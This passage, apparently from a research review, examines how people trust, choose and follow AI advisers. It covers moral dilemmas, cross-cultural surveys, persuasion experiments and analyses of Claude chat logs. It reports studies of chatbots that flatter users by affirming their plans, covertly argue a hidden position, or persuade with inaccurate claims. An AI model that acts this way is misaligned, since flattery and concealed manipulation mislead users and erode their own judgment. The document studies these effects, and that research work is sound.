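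The Russian result is evidence against the idea that people will accept any advice to escape a dilemma. The AI that gave no reasons offered participants an answer 12 times, and they followed it less often than when the voice gave reasons. However, they were answering alongside the AI and had not asked it for advice, so they may not have felt that it was offering them help.

The result also doesn't show that people judged the reasons. One participant said the reasoning AI probably had "all these moral norms uploaded into him", and another agreed that it knew more about morality than they did. These two seem to have taken the justification as evidence of expertise, and so as grounds to defer. A third described something closer to judging the reasons. This participant said the AI had pointed out that everyone in the scenario was in the same position, which made an apparently clear case look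 ambiguous. Researchers could separate these responses by pairing the advice with a justification that sounds equally learned but belongs to a different dilemma. People who are only looking for signs of expertise should find it almost as persuasive.

### Choosing whom to ask

Reasons may matter more when people decide which adviser to consult. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, published in November 2026, surveyed 121 people in the US and UK about their values. The participants then read three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas and chose which chatbot they would ask about a similar decision.

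One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who values kindness above achievement, the first chatbot recommended the party because being there shows care. The second also recommended the party, but said going would strengthen her reputation. The third told her to stay home, saying that caring for a friend also means not overextending herself. So the first matched both her decision and her reasons, the second only her decision, and the third only her reasons.

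Participants chose the chatbot that shared their reasons but not their decision 40 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the one that shared both and 29 percent for the one that shared only their decision. The researchers suggest that people want advice that offers an alternative but still appeals to what they care about. Shared reasons alone were not enough, because the two chatbots that recommended the participant's own decision were about equally popular, though only one shared the participant's reasons.

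A simpler explanation is possible. The researchers inferred "their decision" from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do. Someone who values kindness highly may still want to stay home before a big presentation. For her, the third chatbot gave a reason based on kindness for what she already preferred, instead of offering an alternative.

The preference for shared reasons faded when participants considered the same chatbots for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates, without seeing what the chatbots would say. Participants also turned down all three chatbots more often as the AI's role grew, in 12 percent of cases when they would only consult it, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act for them. A person who only consults an AI can reject its conclusion and keep its reasons,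 but she can't do that once it has replied on her behalf.

The choices were all hypothetical, and the study did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's opinion. It therefore doesn't contradict Landes and colleagues, whose participants also thought better of an AI that gave good reasons. People could choose an adviser for its reasoning and then follow whatever it recommends without examining the reasoning again. To test this, researchers could let people pick their adviser and then remove its reasons without warning on a later dilemma.

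## Differences between countries, cultures and religions

Most participants in the experiments on moral advice lived in Europe or the United States. People elsewhere may expect different things from an adviser, and may be either more or less inclined to treat an AI as an agent.

Researchers have compared countries in three ways. Surveys measure how much people say they trust AI. Advice experiments measure how much people's judgments change after an AI makes a recommendation. In economic games, people play for money with an AI and can cooperate with it or take advantage of it. These methods may rank the same countries differently, because someone could trust AI very little, follow its advice anyway and still feel guilty about cheating it. People in Japan, for example, report less trust in AI than people in the US, yet they treat AI players in games better.

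### Surveys of trust

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic review of more than 500 studies from 62 countries. Average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. It was also high in Singapore and Iraq and low in Germany and Japan, with the US and Canada in between. A separate global survey of 48,340 people found higher trust in emerging economies such as Nigeria, India and Egypt. This roughly agrees with the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, which found stronger aversion to AI where more people had higher education and internet access.

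Part of the 33-point gap between Spain and Malaysia may come from differences in the questions researchers asked. In the global survey, people trusted AI for healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff, and how they ranked these systems varied considerably between cultures. If Malaysian researchers asked mostly about medical AI and Spanish researchers mostly about hiring software, the averages would differ even if people in the two countries agreed about each system.

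People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Suppose people in country A give trust ratings of 75 to AI and 80 to human experts, while people in country B give 60 and 65. Trust in AI is 15 points higher in A, but people in both countries rate AI 5 points below human experts, so people in A may just give higher ratings to everything. Researchers can't detect this with a survey that covers only AI. Everett and colleagues mention such response styles and sampling as reasons why cross-cultural results are hard to interpret. An online survey in Nigeria, for instance, probably reaches a more educated and urban part of the population than the same survey does in Germany.

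Even if the differences are real, their causes are unclear. The systematic review attributes them to people's experience with automation and to cultural values, such as how uncomfortable people are with uncertainty and how readily they accept unequal power. Everett and colleagues suggest that the global survey results may instead reflect trust in governments to regulate AI. If so, people may trust an AI because they believe that somebody inspects it, and researchers could learn little from their answers about whether they see the AI as a tool or an agent.

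Everett and colleagues also describe a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries, in which people feared AI in an occupation more when the abilities they expected it to have did not match those they thought the job required. People in two countries could therefore agree about what AI can do but disagree about whether it should be a judge, because they want different qualities in judges.

### Friends, strangers and machines

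Surveys that compare AI with "humans" don't show which humans participants have in mind. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, asked 577 people in China and the US about AI and people at different social distances. In both countries, participants trusted people close to them more than AI, and AI more than socially distant people.

This supports the idea that people who say they prefer human advice may be picturing someone close to them, while the human adviser in an experiment is usually a stranger. That difference can explain only part of the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do, because trusting someone as a person is different from trusting their knowledge of index funds.

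The shared ranking is more convincing than a difference between the two countries would have been, because a habit of rating everything high or low would not change the order. However, it doesn't show that people regard AI as a kind of acquaintance, since they could also place a seat belt or a bank between friends and strangers if a questionnaire asked them to.

If people treat AI as an agent, those who generally trust other people should also tend to trust machines. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 between the two tendencies in England, so each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The correlation is weaker in Germany and Singapore. These results give some support to the idea that people treat AI as an agent, but a correlation would also appear if some people tended to choose high ratings whatever they thought of AI.

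### Moral advice in 12 countries

The best cross-cultural evidence on moral advice comes from an experiment with 6,896 people in 12 countries, summarised in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026). The psychologist Scott Claessens probably led the experiment with Jim Everett, since Claessens (2026) lists a talk the two prepared under the same title for a June 2025 conference. Everett had earlier run the British studies of artificial moral advisers with Myers.

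Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still adjusted their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. In their review, Everett and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment and add that people changed their judgments about as much after advice from AI as after advice from humans.

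Before the 12-country experiment, the evidence that people follow moral advice from an AI they distrust came mostly from a few single-country samples. That experiment measured both trust and influence in the same people, whereas Myers and Everett had measured only trust.

The overall result is also precise enough that even a small difference in influence between AI and human advisers should have been visible in the full sample. If half the participants received advice from an AI and half from a human, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.05 standard deviations.

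Comparisons between individual countries are much less precise. With about 575 participants per country on average, the margin of error for the gap between AI and human advisers is about 0.16 standard deviations within one country and about 0.23 when comparing the gaps in two countries. The experiment could easily fail to distinguish a country where people trusted AI advisers 0.30 standard deviations less than human ones from a country where they trusted them 0.15 less. The 12 countries also form 66 pairs, so about three would differ significantly by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

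It is therefore easier to establish a common pattern than to rank the countries, but an overall average can hide an exception. Suppose people trust humans more than AI by 0.30 in 11 countries, and AI more than humans by 0.30 in the twelfth. The average gap would still be 0.25 in favour of humans, with no sign of the reversal in the twelfth country.

### Why deontological advice moved people more

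Wolff found a similar pattern among mostly German students, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke. But utilitarian advice seems to have been very effective in the bridge experiments by Krügel and colleagues, which is evidence against this pattern.

The effect of advice depends partly on how many people initially disagree with it. Suppose 70 percent of participants reject a sacrifice and 30 percent accept it, and that any advice persuades one in five of those who disagree with it. Utilitarian advice to accept the sacrifice then changes the minds of 14 percent of participants, while deontological advice to reject it changes the minds of only 6 percent, although the two are equally persuasive. If most participants accept the sacrifice, as they do in the switch version of the trolley problem, deontological advice changes more minds. Researchers therefore need to know what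 participants thought beforehand to compare the two kinds of advice.

People may also hold utilitarian judgments less firmly. In Wolff's fourth study, participants who had first accepted a sacrifice were especially likely to change their decision when an adviser opposed it. Someone who has reluctantly agreed that one person should die to save five may welcome a reason to change their mind.

Across the 12 countries, utilitarian content seems to have reduced both trust and influence, while the word "AI" reduced only trust. This may be because people who dislike a recommendation have a reason to reject it, but those who dislike only its source may find nothing wrong with the advice. That would fit Landes and colleagues' finding that people tend to accept advice that seems good enough. The pattern also suggests that participants reacted more to the values in the advice than to those they imagined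 in the adviser, which is weak evidence against the agent reading.

### The trolley problem in Japan

Ikeda repeated Krügel and colleagues' ChatGPT experiment in Japan and added a group that received no advice. The advice influenced participants' judgments about hitting the switch, but not their judgments about pushing the stranger off the bridge. Krügel and colleagues had found an influence in both cases, and a larger one in the bridge case. The Japanese result therefore confirms that ChatGPT can change moral judgments, but the large effect in the bridge case may not hold everywhere.

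One possible explanation is that people in Japan are more firmly opposed to pushing the stranger. International surveys usually find that Japan has low relational mobility, which is how freely people in a society can choose new relationships and leave old ones. In a reanalysis of international data, Claessens and two colleagues found that relational mobility predicted whether people in a country accepted the sacrifice on the bridge, but not whether they accepted it in the switch version. Where relationships are hard to replace, people may be more reluctant to approve of an act that would make others wary of them, such as pushing a man to his death.

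This would explain why the Japanese results differ from those of the original experiment in the bridge dilemma and match them in the switch dilemma. But a strong norm didn't stop the advice from influencing participants in the original experiment, most of whom, without advice, would presumably have rejected pushing the stranger. For the explanation to hold, the norm would have to be considerably stronger in Japan.

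The difference may also have more mundane causes. The Japanese experiment may have missed an effect on the bridge dilemma by chance, and translated advice may be more or less persuasive than the original. The results also come from two separate experiments with different participants. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same advice in Japan and the US at the same time, with a no-advice group in each country. If the advice changed only the Americans' judgments of the bridge dilemma, and the no-advice groups also differed from each other, the explanation based on norms would be much stronger.

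### Expert advice in India and the OECD

India ranks high on trust in AI in the global survey. Researchers also asked people in India and in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies, about both an AI and a human expert, and the Indian participants trusted the human more. The two findings are compatible, because people who rate AI highly may rate experts even higher.

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Indian and OECD participants differed only slightly in overall and moral trust. They differed most in their trust in the experts' abilities, with Indians trusting the human's more and OECD participants trusting the AI's more. But OECD participants thought the human expert was more morally trustworthy.

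A single trust score would hide the difference between trust in an AI's ability and trust in its moral character. Suppose one group rates an AI at 80 for ability and 40 for moral character, and another rates it at 60 for both. Both groups average 60, but only the first sees the AI as capable but morally doubtful. Everett and colleagues note that many questionnaires combine items about ability, such as "The system is reliable", and items about moral character, such as "The system has integrity", in one scale.

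Despite these differences in trust, neither sample relied much more on one expert than on the other. The 12-country experiment also found that advice people trusted more did not influence them much more, so its result does not depend on one set of researchers or one way of presenting advice.

OECD participants held the human expert more responsible than the AI, while Indian participants held the two equally responsible. Indians may more readily treat an AI as an agent, or they may have held the AI's makers responsible and used the AI's name as shorthand. Participants in both samples accepted a high degree of responsibility themselves, whichever expert had advised them, so it seems unlikely that either group used the AI to escape blame.

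These participants may not represent Indians in general. The researchers recruited them through crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small online jobs for pay, and most people in India have never done such work. The OECD also covers several cultures, since its members include both Mexico and Japan.

People in two countries can also have similar trust in AI for different reasons. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment in which overall trust in algorithms was similar in the US and India. Americans trusted an algorithm less if they worried that it would overlook what was special about them, whereas Indian participants' attitudes were related to how familiar the algorithm was. The American result fits Qin and colleagues' argument that people resist AI where they want personal treatment. If the difference is real, an AI adviser that asked about a user's circumstances might gain more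 trust in the US than in India.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative AI

Karpus and colleagues (2025) compared how people in Japan and the US treat AI in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate, without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each earns 70 points, and if both refuse, each earns 30. If only one refuses, she earns 100 and the other gets nothing. A player who expects her partner to cooperate can earn 30 more points by refusing.

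Americans took advantage of a cooperative AI more than of a cooperative human, while Japanese participants treated the two about the same. The researchers link this difference to guilt. People in Japan seemed to feel about as bad after exploiting an AI as after exploiting a person, while Americans felt less guilty about the AI.

Players' guilt about exploiting an AI suggests that they saw it as having interests of its own, because an instrument such as a thermometer can't be exploited. At least in Japan, this guilt is more direct evidence than a trust score that people see AI as an agent. But players may also be fair because they don't want to be cheats, just as a shopper might return excess change to a self-service till without thinking that the till has interests.

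Players in the games had no question to answer and received no recommendation, so the results don't show that people in Japan would follow an AI's advice more than Americans would. A person may treat an AI fairly and still ignore its advice.

Exploiting an AI also doesn't show distrust. In the example above, a player earns the most by betraying a partner who cooperates, so a player who exploits an AI may be quite confident that it will cooperate. Everett and colleagues make a related point about the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Researchers have put an AI in the second player's place, but an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does, so the amount people send it may not mean the same thing as the amount they send a person.

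### How many countries a comparison needs

Researchers can randomly assign people to an AI or a human adviser, but not to a country. The difference that Karpus and colleagues found between Japan and the US may well be real and still have little to do with culture, because the two countries also differ in language, income, age structure and experience with robots. Comparing two countries is a good way to show that a Western result isn't universal, but it can't separate these possible causes.

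Adding countries to a study strengthens its evidence, but by less than their number suggests. Claessens and colleagues have argued that researchers need to account for nations not being independent of one another, since neighbours often share languages, religions and history. For example, Everett and colleagues report higher trust in AI in countries where English is less common, such as Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. These three are close neighbours, so anything else that Southeast Asian countries have in common would show the same relationship with trust.

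A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information is lost:

effective number of countries = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The effective number of countries is n / (1 + (m − 1) × r), where n is the number of countries, m is the number in each group of similar countries and r is the correlation between countries in the same group. If 12 countries form three groups of four and the correlation is 0.5, the effective number is 12 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 4.8. An analysis explaining differences in trust by religion or income, for example, would then have the equivalent of about five independent countries. Some researchers disagree with making such corrections by default, and Claessens and colleagues have since argued that the correction should depend on how the data came about.

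This problem affects explanations of differences between countries far more than it affects the finding that people in 12 countries generally trust human moral advisers more than AI ones. The difference with the broadest support is that people in many emerging economies report more trust in AI than people in Western Europe do. This difference is large, but it comes from surveys, and there is no good evidence that people in those economies also follow AI advice more. The Japanese and Indian results concern behaviour or responsibility more directly, but each needs a replication with other countries before anyone treats it as a fact about a culture.

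National averages can also mislead when people in one country take more advice in general. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Chinese participants used advice more than German ones because they had a greater preference for averaging, which would apply to human advisers too. If a study gave both groups only AI advice, researchers could mistake this preference for enthusiasm about AI. The comparison needs four groups, with an AI and a human adviser in each country. If the weight of advice is 0.45 for AI and 0.43 for humans in China, and 0.32 and 0.30 in Germany, people in China follow AI more, but the AI label raises the weight by 0.02 in both countries.

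### Religion and the search for guidance

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) found, in two studies with a total of 695 people in the US, that more religious participants were more open to seeking moral advice from AI. This was mainly because they sought guidance from many sources. They were more open to it even though religious people already have scripture, clergy and a community to turn to, and may think that a machine has no place in moral matters.

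This makes sense if religious people are more used to asking others what is right. The philosophical objection to moral deference is based on the ideal that people should work out moral questions for themselves. Someone who regularly consults a priest or a sacred text may not share that ideal, and may see a chatbot as one more source to consult, even if they don't think it has moral authority of its own.

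One person can be more open to AI advice than another and still be less likely to choose it. Suppose a religious woman rates her openness to moral advice at 80 out of 100 for clergy, 70 for friends and 40 for AI, while a man with no religion gives 10, 55 and 30. She is more open to AI than he is, but she ranks it last and he ranks it second. If both had to choose between a chatbot and a priest, she would pick the priest and he would pick the chatbot. She could therefore appear more favourable to AI than he does in a survey about openness, but less favourable in an experiment about choice.

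Zheng and colleagues' explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with a correlation. People who say they seek guidance from many sources will tend to accept almost any source a questionnaire offers, including AI, so the wording of the questions may partly create the link between seeking guidance and accepting AI. Religious and non-religious Americans also differ in age, politics and region. Stratifying the sample made it more representative of the US population but didn't remove those differences.

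The result may not extend to other countries either. Most religious Americans are Christians, and religions differ in who may give moral guidance and on what authority. Believers may rely less on a chatbot if their tradition requires a qualified scholar to rule on a question than if it encourages them to read and judge for themselves. Researchers could test this by offering believers of several religions the same AI advice, with and without a statement that a recognised religious authority had approved it. If approval mattered most in traditions with formal authorities, believers would be relying on the authority behind the AI, and the AI would be more a messenger than a tool or an adviser.

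## Live conversations and everyday use

In most of the experiments so far, the advice was a fixed text. A real chatbot can respond to objections with new arguments, but it can also end up agreeing with the user. If someone describes a plan and the chatbot approves it, she will follow its advice without having been influenced by it, and the weight of advice can't be calculated.

### Discussing a donation

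In the donation experiment mentioned earlier, Maier and colleagues entered about 420 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5 in a live text chat, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone. Those with an adviser stated a provisional amount before the chat.

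The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, since each has a margin of error of between £5 and £6. Compared with no advice, the AI may have lowered donations by as much as £10, but it is unlikely to have raised them by more than about £1.

Participants nevertheless rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 and the human advisers' at 4.4, and found the AI's advice more convincing by a similar margin (d ≈ 0.9). The human advisers were a fairly weak comparison, averaging 65 words per conversation to the AI's 525, and only 64 percent of the people they advised believed their adviser was human.

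The researchers attribute the similar donations to the similar amounts that both kinds of adviser suggested. The AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, not far above the average of £30.40 that people gave without advice. The AI named an amount in 64 percent of its conversations. If participants had given those suggestions a weight of 0.43, as Musso and Kappes's investors did, the average donation would have risen by only 0.64 × 0.43 × (£36.70 − £30.40), or about £1.70, which the experiment was too small to detect.

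The AI also tended to agree with the people it advised, affirming their plans in 87 percent of conversations, while humans did so in 47 percent. But when the researchers gave the model the same decision without a participant, it donated the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. Its moderate suggestions therefore seem to have come largely from the people it was talking to.

These participants trusted an adviser that had no detectable effect on their decision, unlike participants in the moral experiments, who followed an adviser they distrusted. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, 360 people talked to charity chatbots with different personalities. Those who met a pessimistic chatbot found it less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to donate more.

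### A chatbot with a disclosed interest

Greubel and colleagues gave their chatbot a fixed aim, so it could not simply adopt the user's view. Investors first decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to pay into an index fund, then chose between two providers. One deducted 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final value, and the other deducted 6 units and 3 percent. Before any growth or loss, a payment of 100 is worth (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 with the first provider and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second. For a payment of 40, the figures are 34.6 and 33.0, so the first provider is better. Market movements multiply both figures equally, so they can't change which is larger.

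The researchers randomly chose which provider each adviser should promote. Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better provider. The table shows the percentage who did so with advice.

| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no owner named | 87.2 | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 |
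| Member of the public, paid commission | 80.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Financial professional, paid commission | 82.2 | 38.4 | 43.8 |

Some of the bad choices were over-reliance in the strict sense. Among investors who paid in at least 67 units, 88 percent chose the better provider without advice, but only 48 percent did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that their choice would affect the bonus of another participant, who played the bank. This disclosure did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence. Allowing for chance, it could have reduced the 53-point effect by about 7 points at most.

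That counts against the view that people treat the chatbot as an agent. People normally discount a salesman's praise because he would praise the product whether or not it was good, but someone who sees the chatbot as a tool for comparing fees may never ask whether it was designed to favor a product.

But there are other explanations. The researchers did not tell investors which choice earned the bonus, so they could not know whether the bank's interests conflicted with their own. A clearer warning might have worked better, although Greubel and colleagues cite a study in which explicitly disclosing sponsorship didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's influence on purchases. Investors may also have known about the bank's interest and still found the chatbot's case convincing, since few people can easily check how the two fees combine.

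A more serious problem is that every human adviser also had a disclosed commission. Without a group advised by humans who earned no commission, we don't know whether disclosing one makes people warier of a human on this task. If it doesn't, participants who ignored the bank's interest may have been treating the chatbot as they would a person. The experiment would need four groups, each advised by either an AI or a human, with or without a financial interest.

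The humans may have had less influence because their arguments were weaker. GPT-5 mini, the model behind the chatbot, rated the persuasiveness of each transcript without being told who the adviser was. On average, it gave the AI's advice 6.2 out of 9 and the humans' 4.7. When the researchers accounted for these scores, the AI's advantage shrank from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, or to 6.3 in an analysis that also adjusted for style. Because a model may favour text like its own, the transcripts were also rated by Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, with similar results.

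### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was an AI or a human.

Members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and had prepared for about eight hours.

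The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was as persuasive as debaters who had since trained against it, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. Its factual claims also fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

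Arguments didn't make advice on the bridge dilemma more influential, perhaps because people already knew the arguments. But a persuader discussing policy can tell people many things they have never heard. The data also can't rule out that people take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one.

Participants weren't told what they were talking to, so these experiments mostly show what AI can do with words and provide little evidence about whether people see it as a tool or an agent. Participants did find the slower, briefer AI more humanlike, so their guesses about their partner may also have affected the results.

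In the fourth experiment, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity. AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence.

Sample size can't be the main reason AI raised donations here but not in the lottery experiment. Maier and colleagues would easily have detected an effect of 21 percentage points, which would have been about £20 of the lottery prize.

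The AI's instructions are a better explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues told their model to increase donations by explaining what each gift would achieve. Maier and colleagues told theirs only that someone would ask for advice about the decision and that it should stay on topic. This second model suggested amounts close to what people would have given anyway. If it had recommended that everyone give the whole £97, and participants had given that advice a weight of 0.43, donations would have risen by about £29.

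The decisions also differed. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than giving away part of £97, even when the £97 is only a possible prize. People in the lottery experiment also stated an amount before talking to their adviser, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

### Open and hidden persuasion

In both of those experiments, the researchers chose the topic of discussion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built an app similar to ChatGPT and paid US voters to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. For another, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation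 offered a natural opening. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, while one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

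One reason is that the hidden arguments rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But rarity can't explain the whole gap, because the estimated effect on users who did encounter the arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences that mentioned basic income also totaled only 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

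The timing of the measurements also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while a user might have seen a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on policy opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Hidden persuasion can work when people discuss the topic. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues asked users to talk to the chatbot about social media, and secretly instructed it to be positive with some of them and balanced with the others. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. However, a chatbot that has to conceal its aim will usually have fewer chances to argue for it.

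Users who had the open conversation recognised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, rating it 1.55 standard deviations higher on this than people who had a neutral chat did, but it still changed their minds. As with the bank's chatbot, recognising the motive did little to protect users from its influence. People also change their minds after talking to human campaigners whose aim is obvious, so this result is not strong evidence that people see AI as a tool.

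When a chatbot argued secretly, its users found it slightly more biased than other users found theirs and were less willing to recommend it, but they reported about the same trust in it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Commercial chatbots are more likely to agree with their users than to argue with them. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how people in conflict with someone they know were affected by advice from a sycophantic model and from a model less inclined to take their side.

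People who received sycophantic advice were less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. They also trusted the model more, rated its responses more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. The experiments measured intentions, so they don't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

The usual measures of influence track whether people move towards an adviser who disagrees with them, so they miss sycophancy, which can make people surer of what they already believe. Someone might start a conversation with an AI half convinced that her sister is to blame and leave fully convinced. If researchers recorded only whom she blamed before and after the conversation, they would conclude that the AI had no effect.

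Friends take sides too, but Maier and colleagues found that AI advisers affirmed people's plans much more often than human advisers did when both discussed the same decision under similar conditions. They point out that earlier comparisons relied mostly on replies from Reddit, a discussion site where people expect arguments. Developers can make AI less affirming. According to Stanford University (2026), Cheng's team found that even making a model begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

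People only sometimes recognise flattery. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot and grew sceptical if it both complimented them and changed its opinion to match theirs. But *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased.

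In the lottery experiment, participants who felt that their adviser agreed with them tended to find it less manipulative. The correlation was −0.41 for AI advisers and −0.40 for human ones. This gives the agent reading some support, because people seem to judge an AI's motives from the same evidence they use to judge a person's. However, they might also be pleased to get the answer they hoped for from a tool that they don't think has motives.

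### Personal advice and what people say they did

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, participants reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

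Among people who had discussed a problem with the AI, 75.6 percent said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5 percent of those who had discussed hobbies. The high figure for hobbies suggests that many people will follow a casual suggestion, or at least say they have, so the 75.6 percent is not a good measure of how much authority people give AI on serious matters. But even among participants with the most severe problems, 62 percent reported following the advice.

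Giving the chatbot personal information, such as a participant's answers to questions about the problem, raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. This is consistent with Qin and colleagues' argument that people want advice suited to their own case. The increase doesn't favour either reading, because both an instrument and a friend should give more useful advice with more information about the person.

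Following the advice did not make people noticeably happier. Participants who had discussed a problem reported temporarily lower well-being, and at the follow-up their well-being was no better than that of participants who had discussed hobbies. A single conversation may be too little to solve a serious problem. The control group also talked to a friendly chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

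A more basic weakness is that nobody checked these reports against what participants had done, and people may say they followed advice because they wish they had. The researchers also didn't establish what participants would have done without the advice. If a man tells a chatbot he is thinking of asking for a raise and it encourages him, he can truthfully say he followed its advice even if he would have asked anyway. A filter also removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial doesn't show how many people would have followed harmful advice.

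### Handing over judgment

Chat logs avoid one of these problems because they record what people write without a researcher's prompting. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. About 6 percent of users in the sample asked what they should do in their own lives, mostly about health, work, relationships or money.

People can ask an AI for guidance without giving up their own judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were giving up theirs. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team used Claude to rate how far each conversation might distort the user's beliefs, leave moral judgments to the AI, or let the AI choose or carry out actions that should reflect the user's own values.

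Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and accepted Claude's verdict that a partner was "toxic" or "manipulative". Others had Claude write messages and sent them unchanged. A few came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

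Some users clearly treated Claude as more than an instrument. When they gave it authority over themselves, they most often cast it as an expert or mentor, and some called it "Master" and asked permission to do things. But these conversations were rare, and some were role-play. The ratings also can't show how ordinary users see Claude, because the lowest level of the authority scale covers anyone who "treats AI as tool or peer". That groups someone who uses Claude as a calculator with someone who consults it as a colleague.

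The ratings are fairly rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except those the human rated severe.

The logs also mostly show potential effects on users rather than actual ones. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of someone adopting a moral judgment that conflicted with their own values, but they could have confirmed one only if the user had recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to others, but this doesn't show that the advice was good for them or that they took it.

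The logs also don't show whether Claude influenced the user or the user influenced Claude. In conversations about relationships, 21 percent of users pushed back against Claude. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of the conversations where users pushed back and 9 percent of those where they didn't. So a user who seems to accept Claude's verdict at the end may have persuaded Claude to agree with her. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

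Suppose a woman writes that she is exhausted from looking after her father, and Claude replies that a care home would be a reasonable choice. From the chat log and a survey a month later, researchers could learn that she thanked Claude and followed its advice, but not whether she had already decided before she started typing.
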